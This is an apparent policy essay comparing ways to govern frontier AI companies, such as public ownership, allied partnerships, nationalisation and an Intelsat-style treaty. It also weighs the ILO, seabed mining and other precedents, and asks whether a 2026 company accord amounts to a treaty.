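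Sanders wants the public to have both money and control from AI companies. His bill would require AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales to pay a one-time tax of half their stock. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) reports that the commission would use the shares "to block decisions that hurt the American people". His Senate office's *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* also calls for equal representation on each company's board. Half the votes would be enough to block most proposals but not to pass one on its own. If a company later issued new shares to other investors, the public's holding would fall below half unless the law prevented it.

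Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. The bill forbids the fund to sell its shares, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the payments would come from company dividends. Payments of that size would take about $350 billion a year, or 5% of the fund's value. Because the fund would own only half the stock, the companies would have to pay all their shareholders about $700 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic were both losing money when Sanders introduced the bill, so it's hard to see where the cash would come from at first. The bill has almost no chance of passing the present Congress.

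Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, would use separate policies to share AI's wealth and to influence the technology. (This is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) They would share the wealth through taxes, such as one on the energy that data centres use. To influence the technology, they want governments to build public AI models that private companies would have to match, and they cite Apertus, a model made by Swiss public institutions.

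The proposals are easier to judge if raising money and controlling companies are treated as separate goals. A tax can raise money without giving officials a reason to care about a company's share price. Shares have an advantage over a tax on profits, because a company can become enormously valuable without making a profit, but an energy tax can also raise money from such a company. The public model is less convincing as a means of control. Apertus performs well below the leading commercial models, and even a better public model couldn't stop a private company from training a dangerous one. The state needs a regulator, a veto or a majority to do that.

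### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield's partnership would go further than buying shares in existing companies, because governments would help to build the models. He sets it beside three other institutions:

- domestic regulation, under which governments could eventually have to approve large training runs and the release of risky models
- an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, which would align national rules and check that states enforce them
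- a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without certified rules couldn't import the most advanced AI chips.

Access to chips is the main incentive to join any of the four. The partnership would start with a pilot project. Its members would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a computing cluster (probably in the United States) and train one frontier model. If the pilot went well, they would invest more in each new generation. Chipmakers might eventually sell their newest chips only to the partnership. Private developers could then join it, build on its models or train smaller ones of their own.

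Belfield mentions Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, as a possible comparison but considers the F-35 programme more relevant because of its military importance. Lockheed Martin leads the work on the aircraft, allied countries share the cost and the US government is in charge. He expects the same division of power in AI, where the US government would make the final decisions, while allies and companies would negotiate terms before joining, raise objections and leave if they were unhappy enough.

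A company's threat to leave would weaken as the project grew, because it couldn't train a competing model once the partnership had secured all the newest chips. The Netherlands and Taiwan would have a stronger position, because the supply of advanced chips depends on the Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC. American AI companies would end up closer to defence contractors than to partners. The leading state can also force a member out, as the United States did when it removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 after Turkey bought a Russian air defence system.

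Belfield compares his partnership with a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. In his own judgement, the partnership ranks highest on five, including safety and legitimacy, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. The safety ranking depends partly on having several decision-makers who can restrain a reckless one, yet he expects the US government to decide alone. He answers that the government would still have to keep most members "more or less on board", which would limit its power, but much less than a vote would.

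He also argues that clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars will give companies and governments a reason to share the cost. Private investors have since supplied funding close to that scale. OpenAI raised $122 billion in one round in March 2026, though Nairametrics reports that it later cut its target for the autumn round from at least $30 billion to $15–20 billion as investors grew more cautious.

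Other countries could try something similar without the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized countries pool their computing power, researchers and data, much as European countries pooled resources to build Airbus. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But many of them may now work in California, and the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power. Belfield treats an allied project without the United States as a second-best option, partly because its East Asian members would still depend on American military protection.

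### The case for nationalisation

Supporters of nationalisation think all these arrangements leave too much power with the companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a handful of oligarchs can't be trusted with it. He criticises a draft bill from Anthropic for letting regulators block a model only when it threatens more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. He also says that outsiders can't see into the labs, so they can't tell whether warnings of human extinction are sincere or a way to raise share prices.

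Public ownership would address several of these complaints. The state could open the labs' records and, because it would own all the labs, slow them all down at once. It wouldn't need to release a model early to satisfy investors. Belfield accepts part of this case. He thinks commercial pressure makes private projects less safe, and that a national project would be the best protected against theft.

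But he doubts it will happen, partly because of the price. OpenAI and Anthropic together are valued at more than $2.2 trillion, based on OpenAI's latest valuation and the $965 billion that AP reported for Anthropic in June. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. A president also couldn't easily take the companies by decree, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman had no authority to seize steel mills without Congress.

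The most serious objection to nationalisation is the power it would give the executive branch. Anthropic could turn down the military over mass surveillance because it was a private company, but managers of a nationalised Anthropic would work for the government making the request. Belfield points to the Manhattan Project as a warning, because its leaders hid its spending from the cabinet, the vice president and most of Congress. Supporters of nationalisation can reply that a few executives already have dangerous power and that voters can't remove them, though those executives don't also command the police and the army.

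Nationalisation might also drive away staff. Secure government sites often require citizenship, intrusive background checks and work in windowless rooms without personal phones. Belfield expects such rules to hurt recruitment and slow research, but the partnership he proposes would also need strict security, so this is only partly an argument against public ownership. One compromise is the model used by American nuclear weapons laboratories such as Los Alamos. The government owns the laboratory and sets its mission, while a private contractor runs it and employs the scientists outside the civil service.

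A single national project would also reduce the variety of approaches. Belfield estimates that centralisation could cut the number of Western frontier projects from perhaps four to one, and he admits that this applies to his partnership as well. If that project chose a poor method for keeping its models under control, there would be no domestic rival at the same level using a better one. But the merger would end the race among American companies that, according to Amodei, stops each of them from slowing down alone. It would not ease the race with China, and a government that owned the only American competitor might feel more pressure from that race than the companies do.

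## Have companies ever signed international agreements alongside states?

Yes, but companies have usually signed a separate document from the states, or the shared document has had no legal force. The closest precedent for a binding arrangement is Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites. States joined it by treaty, and telecommunications bodies, including an American company with private shareholders, became investors by signing a second agreement. Belfield mentions Intelsat only briefly in his plan for an allied AI partnership, but other writers have used it as their main model.

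### Two agreements for one satellite system

Congress started the process by authorising the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT) in the Communications Satellite Act of 1962. The U.S. Code (2004) describes COMSAT as a for-profit corporation that is not an agency of the US government. Telephone and telegraph companies held half the shares and the general public held the rest. The president appointed three of the 15 directors.

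In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat under interim agreements, with COMSAT as its manager. Its satellites covered the whole world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Permanent agreements took effect in February 1973.

The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), the main treaty, published by the United Nations, had only states as parties. Each state also had to sign a second document, the Operating Agreement, or choose a telecommunications body, "public or private", to sign it. Most states chose a state-owned telephone company. *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, notes that the United States was the only founding nation to choose a private company.

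The two memberships depended on each other. A state could not join until it or its chosen body had signed the Operating Agreement, and if the state left, its signatory had to leave too. The treaty divided the work among four organs:

- The Assembly of Parties, where each state had one vote, normally met every two years. It considered long-term policy and could amend the treaty or expel a state.
- The Meeting of Signatories, where each signatory had one vote, met every year. It set general rules on access to the satellites, the division of capacity and the prices.
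- The Board of Governors approved budgets and contracts and was responsible for building and running the satellites. Its members voted according to how much they had invested.
- An executive staff carried out the board's decisions. The board appointed the director general, and the Assembly had to confirm the choice.

No organ could interfere with powers the treaty gave to another. For instance, the states could not cancel a satellite contract that the board had approved, and the investors could not rewrite the treaty.

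### Votes in proportion to use

A signatory's investment share depended on how much it used the satellites. A telephone company responsible for 10% of the use supplied about 10% of the capital and had about 10% of the votes on the board. Smaller signatories could combine their shares to get a seat.

Under the interim agreements, this formula gave the United States control. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, reports that the American share began at 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed support from other members holding 12.5% of the votes, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If the members still disagreed after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly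 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

The permanent treaty weakened the American position. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, however much its signatory had invested, and the other governors divided any excess equally. If the largest signatory were entitled to 52% on a board of 21, its governor would cast 40%, and each of the other 20 governors would gain 0.6 percentage points.

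The board could approve a substantive decision in two ways. It needed either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their shares. A governor with 40% of the votes could block the first route alone, because the others had only 60%. But on a board of 21, any 18 governors could use the second route, so the largest investor lost its veto and needed three allies to block a decision, though it kept a great deal of influence.

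A signatory that failed to meet its duties under these agreements had three months after a formal notice to correct the problem. If it didn't, the board could suspend its rights and the Meeting of Signatories could expel it. After an expulsion, the signatory's state had to take over the role, choose a new signatory or leave Intelsat. A signatory that didn't pay its capital contributions was suspended automatically after three months. Legal disputes between states, or between a state and Intelsat, went to arbitration if the parties couldn't settle them, but a dispute between a state and a signatory went to arbitration only if both agreed.

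### How Washington instructed its signatory

COMSAT cast the American votes on the board, although it was a business with shareholders. The treaty left relations between a state and its signatory to that state's own law. A government that owned its telephone company could give it orders, but the United States needed a statute to direct COMSAT.

Under the Communications Satellite Act, the president supervised COMSAT's dealings with foreign governments and international bodies to keep them consistent with American foreign policy. COMSAT had to tell the State Department when it began business negotiations abroad, and the department advised it on foreign policy. If COMSAT acted against the purposes of the Act, the attorney general could ask a court to stop it.

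Congress sometimes dictated the content of an instruction. In 1985 it told the secretary of state to instruct the American signatory to ensure that Intelsat supplied documents on its revenues and costs. American officials wanted to verify that Intelsat's prices on certain routes reflected the cost of service.

The arrangement became more awkward when Congress wanted to privatise Intelsat, since COMSAT had its own money at stake. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999) reports on an early version of the privatisation bill, which would have required COMSAT to consult the government before voting on privatisation and to follow its instructions. The report also called for safeguards against conflicts of interest if another company bought COMSAT, as Lockheed Martin later did. The committee did not want to require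 that instructions be written, because international negotiations could move too quickly.

The law Congress passed in 2000 gave COMSAT a reason to want the government's instructions in writing anyway. According to the U.S. Code, COMSAT was not liable for carrying out a "specific, written instruction of the United States", but its status as a signatory gave it no other immunity. A written instruction would also show later whether the government or the company had made a particular decision.

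COMSAT had a further conflict of interest, because it managed the system in which it was the largest investor. It evaluated bids, negotiated contracts and operated the control centre. The permanent treaty let this continue for six more years, with Intelsat paying COMSAT's costs plus a fixed fee. Until a director general took office, a secretary general kept the board informed about COMSAT's work but had no power to supervise it. Other members ended COMSAT's management role as soon as the transition was over in 1979.

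### Why Intelsat became a private company

For years Intelsat was the only wholesale provider of some global satellite services. In the mid-1980s the United States began to encourage competitors, and PanAmSat started launching its own satellites in 1988. Undersea fibre-optic cables also took much of the telephone traffic.

Intelsat's competitors complained that it was immune from lawsuits and often paid no tax. According to GAO, Intelsat's managers thought that decisions took too long because so many governments and signatories were involved. Intelsat had 143 member countries by 1999, when it announced that it would privatise.

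Congress used access to the American market to influence the terms of Intelsat's privatisation. The 2000 law barred Intelsat from offering additional services until it had privatised, and required the US government to oppose its applications for new orbital positions. On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets to a new company in Bermuda. The signatories received shares in proportion to their investments, including 21.8% for COMSAT. Four private equity firms bought out the former shareholders in January 2005 (SpaceNews, 2005).

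After the states gave up the business, they kept a small intergovernmental body whose limited public duty was to protect service to countries that might otherwise lose it. The body was still meeting American officials in Washington in late 2024, according to ITSO (2024).

### Intelsat as a model for advanced AI

MacAskill and Hadshar apply this history to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. They think Intelsat is a useful addition to the usual models for an international AGI project, such as the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, because AGI would be mainly a commercial technology. They do not claim that governments should necessarily build AGI together.

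MacAskill and Hadshar base their case partly on the fact that the United States could have built the satellites alone. COMSAT had the money and had ordered its first satellite before the interim agreements existed. The United States still shared control because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to accept ground stations. Its allies gained access to the technology and a say in how Intelsat ran the system. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that both sides could gain from a similar deal on AI.

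They also point to the speed of the negotiations, with only two years between the 1962 Act and the interim agreements. The United States negotiated with a few rich allies rather than the whole United Nations, agreed to renegotiate later and got favourable terms for the early years. An AI project could likewise start with a few countries that had full access to the technology, then admit others with more limited access.

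The project could also influence the kind of AI that companies build. Without Intelsat, the telephone company AT&T would probably have built a system serving mainly rich countries. The government instead got satellites in fixed positions above the equator, which could serve poorer countries with cheaper ground stations.

Forethought identifies four main differences between satellites and AGI:

- AGI could be worth far more money. This might make a deal easier, because even a small share would be valuable, but it would also make it more important to share the benefits with countries outside the project.
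- It would matter more to armed forces, so the United States might refuse to share it. Intelsat had trouble getting technical information from military satellite projects even in its own time.
- Governments have been less involved in developing it. American public agencies did much of the early satellite research and controlled all the country's rockets, whereas private companies lead in AI and own most of the chips.
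- The allies' role in making advanced chips gives them more bargaining power than they had over satellites, which could slow the talks.

MacAskill and Hadshar think these differences do not undermine the model and in some respects strengthen the case for it. Intelsat's history is convincing evidence that a powerful state will sometimes share control of a profitable technology, but much weaker evidence that a shared body could restrain one. Intelsat's members wanted more satellites and more telephone calls, so it rarely had to make them give up something they badly wanted. An AI project might have to stop its largest investor from training or releasing a model.

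Expulsion from Intelsat also became a less serious penalty once members could use PanAmSat or a cable instead. An AI project would have the same problem if a company could leave and train a competing model. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a note on work that he does not plan to continue, MacAskill (2026) wants the project to have a monopoly on AGI development, in practice or in law, while preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. The monopoly would make expulsion a serious penalty, but it would also make control of the project more dangerous.

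The voting formula would also need to change. If votes followed computing power, the United States would be entitled to about 75%. Intelsat's cap would limit it to 40%, and the other governors would share the 35 points above the cap. Even then, whoever was training the largest models, which most need outside scrutiny, would have the most influence.

Another difficulty is that each state had only one signatory. Designating OpenAI would give it an enormous advantage over Google and Anthropic, so Congress would probably have to create a company like COMSAT, perhaps with shares for all the developers and some directors chosen by the president. The treaty also exempted separate satellites built solely for national security. A similar exemption for AI would leave some of the most dangerous systems outside the agreement.

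Intersputnik's *Establishment Agreement*, which founded the Soviet Union's rival satellite organisation, also distinguishes member governments from the telecommunications bodies that sign an operating agreement. This form therefore doesn't depend on American politics or private ownership.

### Employers and workers at the International Labour Organization

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, lets private groups vote on the text of treaties. Only states can be members, but each member sends four delegates to the annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. The government nominates the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative employers' and workers' organisations. These delegates vote as individuals and can vote against their own government.

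The conference needs two-thirds of the votes cast to adopt a labour treaty, which it calls a convention. If everyone votes, employers have a quarter of the votes, so they cannot block a convention alone, but they can with slightly more than a sixth of the government delegates. An adopted convention binds only the states that ratify it, although every member must put it before its parliament or other competent authority.

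An individual company therefore has no seat and does not sign conventions. It has to follow a convention's rules only once national law puts them into effect. Employers still help supervise how states apply the conventions. States report on the conventions they have ratified, independent experts examine the reports, and a committee of governments, employers and workers discusses the worst cases in public. Employers' and workers' organisations can also file formal complaints against a state.

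The ILO cannot fine anyone. If a state ignores the findings of a commission of inquiry, the conference can recommend that other members take action. It first used this power in 2000, against Myanmar over forced labour. Myanmar accepted an ILO liaison officer in 2002 and a complaints procedure for victims in 2007, so this kind of pressure can work, though slowly.

The ILO's wider record is mixed. Every member state had ratified the convention against the worst forms of child labour by 2020, yet the ILO and UNICEF still counted about 138 million children in child labour in 2024. The United States has ratified only 14 of the ILO's more than 190 conventions. Employers have also challenged the ILO's supervisory experts. In 2012 they disputed the experts' view that an ILO convention protects the right to strike, and the conference committee failed to agree on which cases to discuss that year. In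 2023 the ILO's governing body asked the International Court of Justice for its opinion on the right to strike.

The ILO is a precedent for giving AI companies votes without giving them control. Governments have half the votes in the ILO, and employers and workers have a quarter each. An AI body would need a group to balance the developers, but this group would be harder to find because the people a frontier model might harm have no organisation comparable to a trade union.

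### Mining companies and their sponsoring states

Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority controls mining of the seabed beyond national waters. A company can sign a contract with the Authority to explore for minerals there, but only if a state that is party to the convention sponsors it. The company must have that state's nationality, or the state or its nationals must effectively control it.

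The contract binds the company directly. The Authority can inspect the company's work and impose fines, and it can suspend or end the contract for serious, persistent and wilful violations. The sponsoring state has separate duties under the convention.

In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea explained those duties in an advisory opinion. The Authority had asked for it after questions from Nauru, a small Pacific island state that wanted to sponsor a mining company but could not afford the cost of a major accident. The judges concluded that a sponsoring state must do its best to make the company comply. It has to pass and enforce suitable laws, because a contract with the company is not enough. It also has some duties of its own, such as taking precautions when the scientific evidence is uncertain.

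A sponsoring state is liable for damage the company causes only if the state failed in its own duties and that failure led to the damage. If the state supervised properly and the company could not pay, the loss might go uncovered. The judges suggested that the Authority could set up a fund for such cases.

They also rejected easier standards for poorer sponsoring countries, because companies might otherwise register wherever the rules were weak, as shipowners have long done with flags of convenience. AI developers would have the same incentive if an agreement let them choose their sponsor.

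The Authority has issued about 30 exploration contracts but has spent years arguing over the rules for extraction, so it is hard to judge how well this system controls commercial mining. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiary holds a contract sponsored by Nauru, lost patience. In April 2025 its American subsidiary applied to the US government, which has never joined the convention, for permission to mine in international waters under a 1980 American law. A company can escape much of the pressure from its sponsor if a powerful state outside the agreement offers it another licence.

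### A code for private security companies

In 2007 guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 people in Nisour Square in Baghdad. The following year Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross completed the Montreux Document on private military and security companies, with the support of 17 states, including the United States, China and Iraq. Companies cannot join it. The document restates the existing legal duties of states that hire these companies, states where they operate and states where they are based. It also lists more than 70 good practices, such as checking a company's record before hiring it, but creates no new legal obligations.

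Fifty-eight of the companies signed their own International Code of Conduct in Geneva in 2010. They promised to limit the use of force, vet and train guards, report incidents and hear complaints. More than 700 companies had signed by 2013, but at that point signing required very little of them.

That year governments, companies and civil society groups set up an association in Geneva to oversee the code. Each group has four of the 12 seats on its board. The association certifies companies, monitors their work and handles complaints, and it can suspend or expel a member. Only about 135 companies joined at the start, roughly a fifth of those that had signed the code. Some of the others may have gone out of business or stopped this kind of work, but the drop suggests that many were more willing to sign the code than to pay for oversight.

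The association cannot fine a company or stop it from operating. Stronger pressure comes from customers and national law. The US State Department has required membership from companies bidding for its main contracts to protect diplomats. Swiss law requires security companies that work abroad from Switzerland to sign the otherwise voluntary code.

Companies that don't need such customers can ignore the system. Russia's Wagner Group, which fought in Ukraine and several African countries, never joined the association, and Russia has not endorsed the Montreux Document. Pressure from customers is more promising for frontier AI, because governments buy a lot of AI and could refuse to buy from developers that reject outside checks. A developer with enough private customers could still reject those checks.

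### The Christchurch Call and the Paris Call

States and companies have signed voluntary agreements together. In March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Two months later New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, with 17 countries, the European Commission and eight technology companies as its first supporters.

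Under the Call, governments promise to enforce their laws against terrorist content online, and companies promise to prevent uploads of such content and reduce its spread through live broadcasts. Both promise to cooperate in emergencies. The Call has a network of civil society advisers, but it gives nobody the power to inspect a company or punish a supporter.

The Christchurch Call led technology companies to turn their joint forum on terrorist content into an independent organisation and develop procedures for sharing information during an attack. When a gunman broadcast the murder of ten people in Buffalo, New York, in 2022, the streaming site Twitch cut him off within two minutes of the first shots, but copies still spread on other sites. It's difficult to say how much of the improvement came from the Call, since public anger and the threat of regulation also gave the companies strong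 reasons to act.

The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which France launched in November 2018, is broader. (The AI declaration with a similar name that OpenAI and Anthropic signed is a separate text.) More than a thousand states, companies and other organisations now endorse the Paris Call's nine principles, which include protecting elections from foreign interference and preventing companies from hacking back at attackers. No public body checks whether supporters follow the principles. The United States joined both calls only in 2021, and neither China nor Russia supports the Paris Call.

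Both calls show how quickly a text can attract signatures when breaking it has few consequences. The AI commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024 are also voluntary.

| Arrangement | Who signs | What binds each signatory | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1973–2001 | States sign the treaty; states or their chosen telecommunications bodies sign the Operating Agreement | The treaty binds states; the Operating Agreement binds its signatories, along with their duties under the treaty | The Assembly for states; the board and the Meeting of Signatories for signatories | Expulsion for either; a signatory can first lose its rights temporarily |
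| International Labour Organization | States ratify; employers and workers vote on the text | Conventions bind states that ratify; national law binds companies | Independent experts and a committee of governments, employers and workers | Public criticism, an inquiry and, rarely, recommended action by other members |
| Deep-sea mining | States join the convention; companies sign contracts with the Authority | The convention binds states; contracts bind companies | The Authority and the sponsoring state | Fines or loss of the contract for the company; liability for a state whose poor supervision led to damage |
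| Private security | States endorse the Montreux Document; companies sign the code | Existing law binds states; membership rules bind companies in the association, and some contracts and national laws add force | The association, for its members | Suspension or expulsion, and possible loss of contracts |
| Christchurch and Paris Calls | States and companies support the same text | Nothing in law, beyond duties they already have | No body with power to inspect | Criticism and damage to reputation |

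## Does the comparison with treaties hold?

The comparison with treaties works well for agreements between states about AI, but poorly for pledges that companies sign with their own government. A pledge like the Accord is not legally a treaty, and it lacks most of the features that give states a reason to keep one. Many treaties also have hardly any enforcement, so weak enforcement is a smaller difference than it seems.

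### What the comparisons are meant to justify

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made one of the best-known comparisons in *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017). He was worried about governments hacking companies and civilians in peacetime. He wanted a treaty in which governments promised not to attack private companies or critical infrastructure, and to tell software makers about flaws instead of stockpiling them. An independent body would investigate attacks and publish evidence of which state was responsible, a role he compared to the IAEA's. Technology companies would separately pledge to protect customers everywhere and not to help anyone carry out attacks.

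Smith made the comparison to justify limits on governments. He gave companies a role like that of the Red Cross, which helps civilians in wartime under the Geneva Conventions without being a party to them. This role respects the legal difference between states and companies, but it does not transfer easily to frontier AI, where the companies make the technology that needs limits. *Microsoft Wants a Digital Geneva Convention*, a comment from the Michigan Journal of International Law, describes the companies' pledge as perhaps the part most likely to succeed, because companies can adopt standards faster than states. In April 2018, 34 companies signed such a pledge, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, but governments have never adopted the convention.

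In *The AI power paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then led the AI company Inflection, argued that technology companies should be "signatories to any agreements on AI", because rules that leave out the people who control the technology will fail. Companies would not have the same rights as states, which would keep a final veto over policy. Bremmer and Suleyman used the comparison with treaties to justify giving companies a role in making these agreements, a role Suleyman's own company might have hoped to have.

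AI companies' power is a good reason to bind them by rules, but it doesn't show that the rules need their consent. Bremmer and Suleyman also expected a handful of businesses to determine how AI developed over the next few years, whatever Washington or Brussels did. The export-control order against Fable 5 suggests otherwise. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, recounts in Persuasion that it made Anthropic disable Mythos as well. Bremmer has since turned to another danger, which GZERO Media's *why governments vs big tech is the wrong question* calls the "frightening fusion of tech power and state power".

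Their premise could still come true. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes how a company with a lead of a few months might pull far ahead once AI greatly speeds up AI research. Police and armed forces could then depend on that company's models for protection, and a government might have to bargain with it much as it bargains with another state. To prevent this, Cotra is interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with a third party checking both. A government would need to impose these rules before a company became too powerful to regulate.

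President Trump's comparisons were looser. He called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026) quotes him more fully, including his remarks that "the biggest people in the world" had signed it and that it was "a form of protection". He was offering reassurance without legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for the companies as "police yourselves".

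To call the Accord "morally binding" is more or less to admit that it has no legal force. "Constitution" is an overstatement, since a constitution creates and limits public powers, and the Accord does neither. This grand language also came amid opposition to a real international agreement. A week earlier at the United Nations, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had called for "a single set of global principles and standards", while Trump and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, rejected any pre-emptive regulation. MercoPress describes the Accord as putting Washington's position into practice.

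### The legal test and the Iranian oil case

The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as an agreement "concluded between States in written form and governed by international law". A companion convention of 1986 covers international organisations. A document's title does not affect whether it is a treaty, so states can call a treaty an "accord", but a company's pledge does not become a treaty by using that name. The Accord does not meet the definition because only one state signed it.

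Judges faced a harder case in a dispute over Iranian oil, where a contract with a company looked a lot like a treaty. In 1932 Iran cancelled a concession held by the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, a British company whose largest shareholder was the British government. Britain took the dispute to the Council of the League of Nations. With the League's help, Iran and the company signed a new concession in April 1933. Iran's parliament ratified it, and the League Council received the text.

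Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, and Britain sued at the International Court of Justice. The court could hear the case only if it concerned a treaty that Iran had accepted after September 1932, when Iran ratified its declaration on the court's jurisdiction. Britain therefore argued that the 1933 concession was both a contract with the company and a treaty with Britain.

In the *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case* (1952), the International Court of Justice held that the concession was "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation", and so not a treaty with Britain. Because Britain was not a party to the contract, Iran could not demand from Britain anything that the company owed, and Iran owed Britain nothing under it. The judges decided by nine votes to five that they had no jurisdiction, as the US State Department's *Editorial Note* records.

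The concession was a contract rather than a treaty, even though a parliament approved it, the League of Nations mediated and Britain held shares in the company. An agreement between OpenAI and a foreign government would likewise be a contract, even if the US government took a 5% stake in OpenAI.

The judges did not decide whether Iran had broken the concession contract, and their ruling did not make the contract worthless. It had clauses that barred one-sided changes and sent disputes to arbitration. The Accord has neither clause, so besides not being a treaty, it is also weaker than the concession contract.

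### A missile treaty and a company pledge

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty is a useful standard for judging the Accord because it had nearly every feature a treaty can have.

Each state's consent bound later governments too, and each state could make people and companies on its territory comply. International law doesn't require a state to answer to its public for its consent to count. The Soviet signature counted even though Soviet citizens had little say. People often say that accountability to the public gives a state's consent weight, and that is a good political argument for treaties.

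A company can commit only itself. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Their companies therefore have no commitments under the Accord, whereas a treaty could have applied to all three through American law.

During ratification, the US Senate had several months to question officials about the missile treaty before approving it by 93 votes to 5. The Accord needed no later approval from Congress, or even from the companies' own boards. This made it much quicker to conclude, but nobody outside the negotiations had a chance to ask what "robust internal controls" meant.

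Parties to a treaty in force must keep it in good faith, a rule called *pacta sunt servanda* (Latin for "agreements must be kept"). No such rule applies to the Accord. A state also cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, whereas a company that signed the Accord would have to obey a court order or statute that conflicted with its pledge.

Each superpower gave up missiles in return for the other doing the same, so each had a reason to comply. If one side seriously breached the treaty, the other could suspend it or leave. The United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

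The US government can't respond to a breach of the Accord in this way, because it promised the companies nothing that it could withhold. Reciprocity is more plausible among the six companies, because each fears falling behind the others. But if one company dropped its safety controls and a rival responded by dropping its own, the public would be worse off.

The missile treaty also let each side check the other. Soviet inspectors spent years watching the gates of a factory in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for one of the banned missiles. The factory belonged to a private company, Hercules, which was not a party to the treaty, but the American government's agreement was enough to allow the inspections. Under the Accord, each company picks its own auditor, and no signatory has a right to check another.

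If a state breaks a treaty, general international law requires it to stop and to repair the damage, even when the treaty says nothing about this. There may be no court with power to hear the complaint, as Britain found in 1952, but the duty still exists. The Accord sets no consequences for a breach, so only ordinary national law could supply any.

### Where the comparison is fairer to companies

Few treaties check compliance as thoroughly as the missile treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which helped draft it, secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme for years after joining. A company that hires a competent auditor under the Accord may face closer checks than a state does under that convention.

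Treaties in general also have a poor record. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies and found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to make treaties more effective. A treaty therefore doesn't guarantee results, but this finding doesn't favor the Accord either, because the Accord has no enforcement and so resembles the treaties that usually fail.

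Soft law can later become binding. The Basel III rules, which central banks and bank supervisors agreed on after the financial crisis of 2007–08, had no legal force until governments wrote them into national law. Something similar has begun in AI. Anthropic voluntarily published a safety framework in 2023, other developers promised at a summit in Seoul the following year to write their own, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish and follow one.

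The Accord mentions the possibility of later legislation, so it could develop in the same way. It could also give legislators a reason to wait. Which happens may depend on whether anyone with the power to legislate wants to. California's legislature did, but Trump rejected new rules at the United Nations in the week before he signed the Accord.

Access to data is another reasonable argument for joint governance. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the research institute Chatham House, notes that private companies hold most of the data on what AI systems can do and how they fail.

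Chemical companies advised the negotiators of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention and let them try out inspections at working plants. An international agency now inspects more than 200 commercial sites in a typical year. The companies admit the inspectors because national laws require it, without having to sign the treaty themselves. AI developers could help design inspections on the same terms.

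A contract with a company can be easier to enforce than a treaty with a state. If the contract has an arbitration clause, the winner of an arbitration can ask courts in more than 170 countries to enforce the award against the loser's property. A company can't plead sovereign immunity, as a state often can. The American government can also penalise companies that break security agreements with it. In 2024 it disclosed that T-Mobile had paid $60 million for breaking an agreement that was a condition of its merger with Sprint. T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and had not reported some of the incidents promptly.

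The comparison with treaties can lead governments to ask too little of a company. A government that wants a firm promise from OpenAI could put it in a purchasing contract, with a right to inspect and a fixed penalty for breach. The government wouldn't need another state, a ratification vote or a new international court. The contract would cover only what the two sides agreed to, and a developer that didn't want the government's business could refuse to sign.

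### Inspectors for AI

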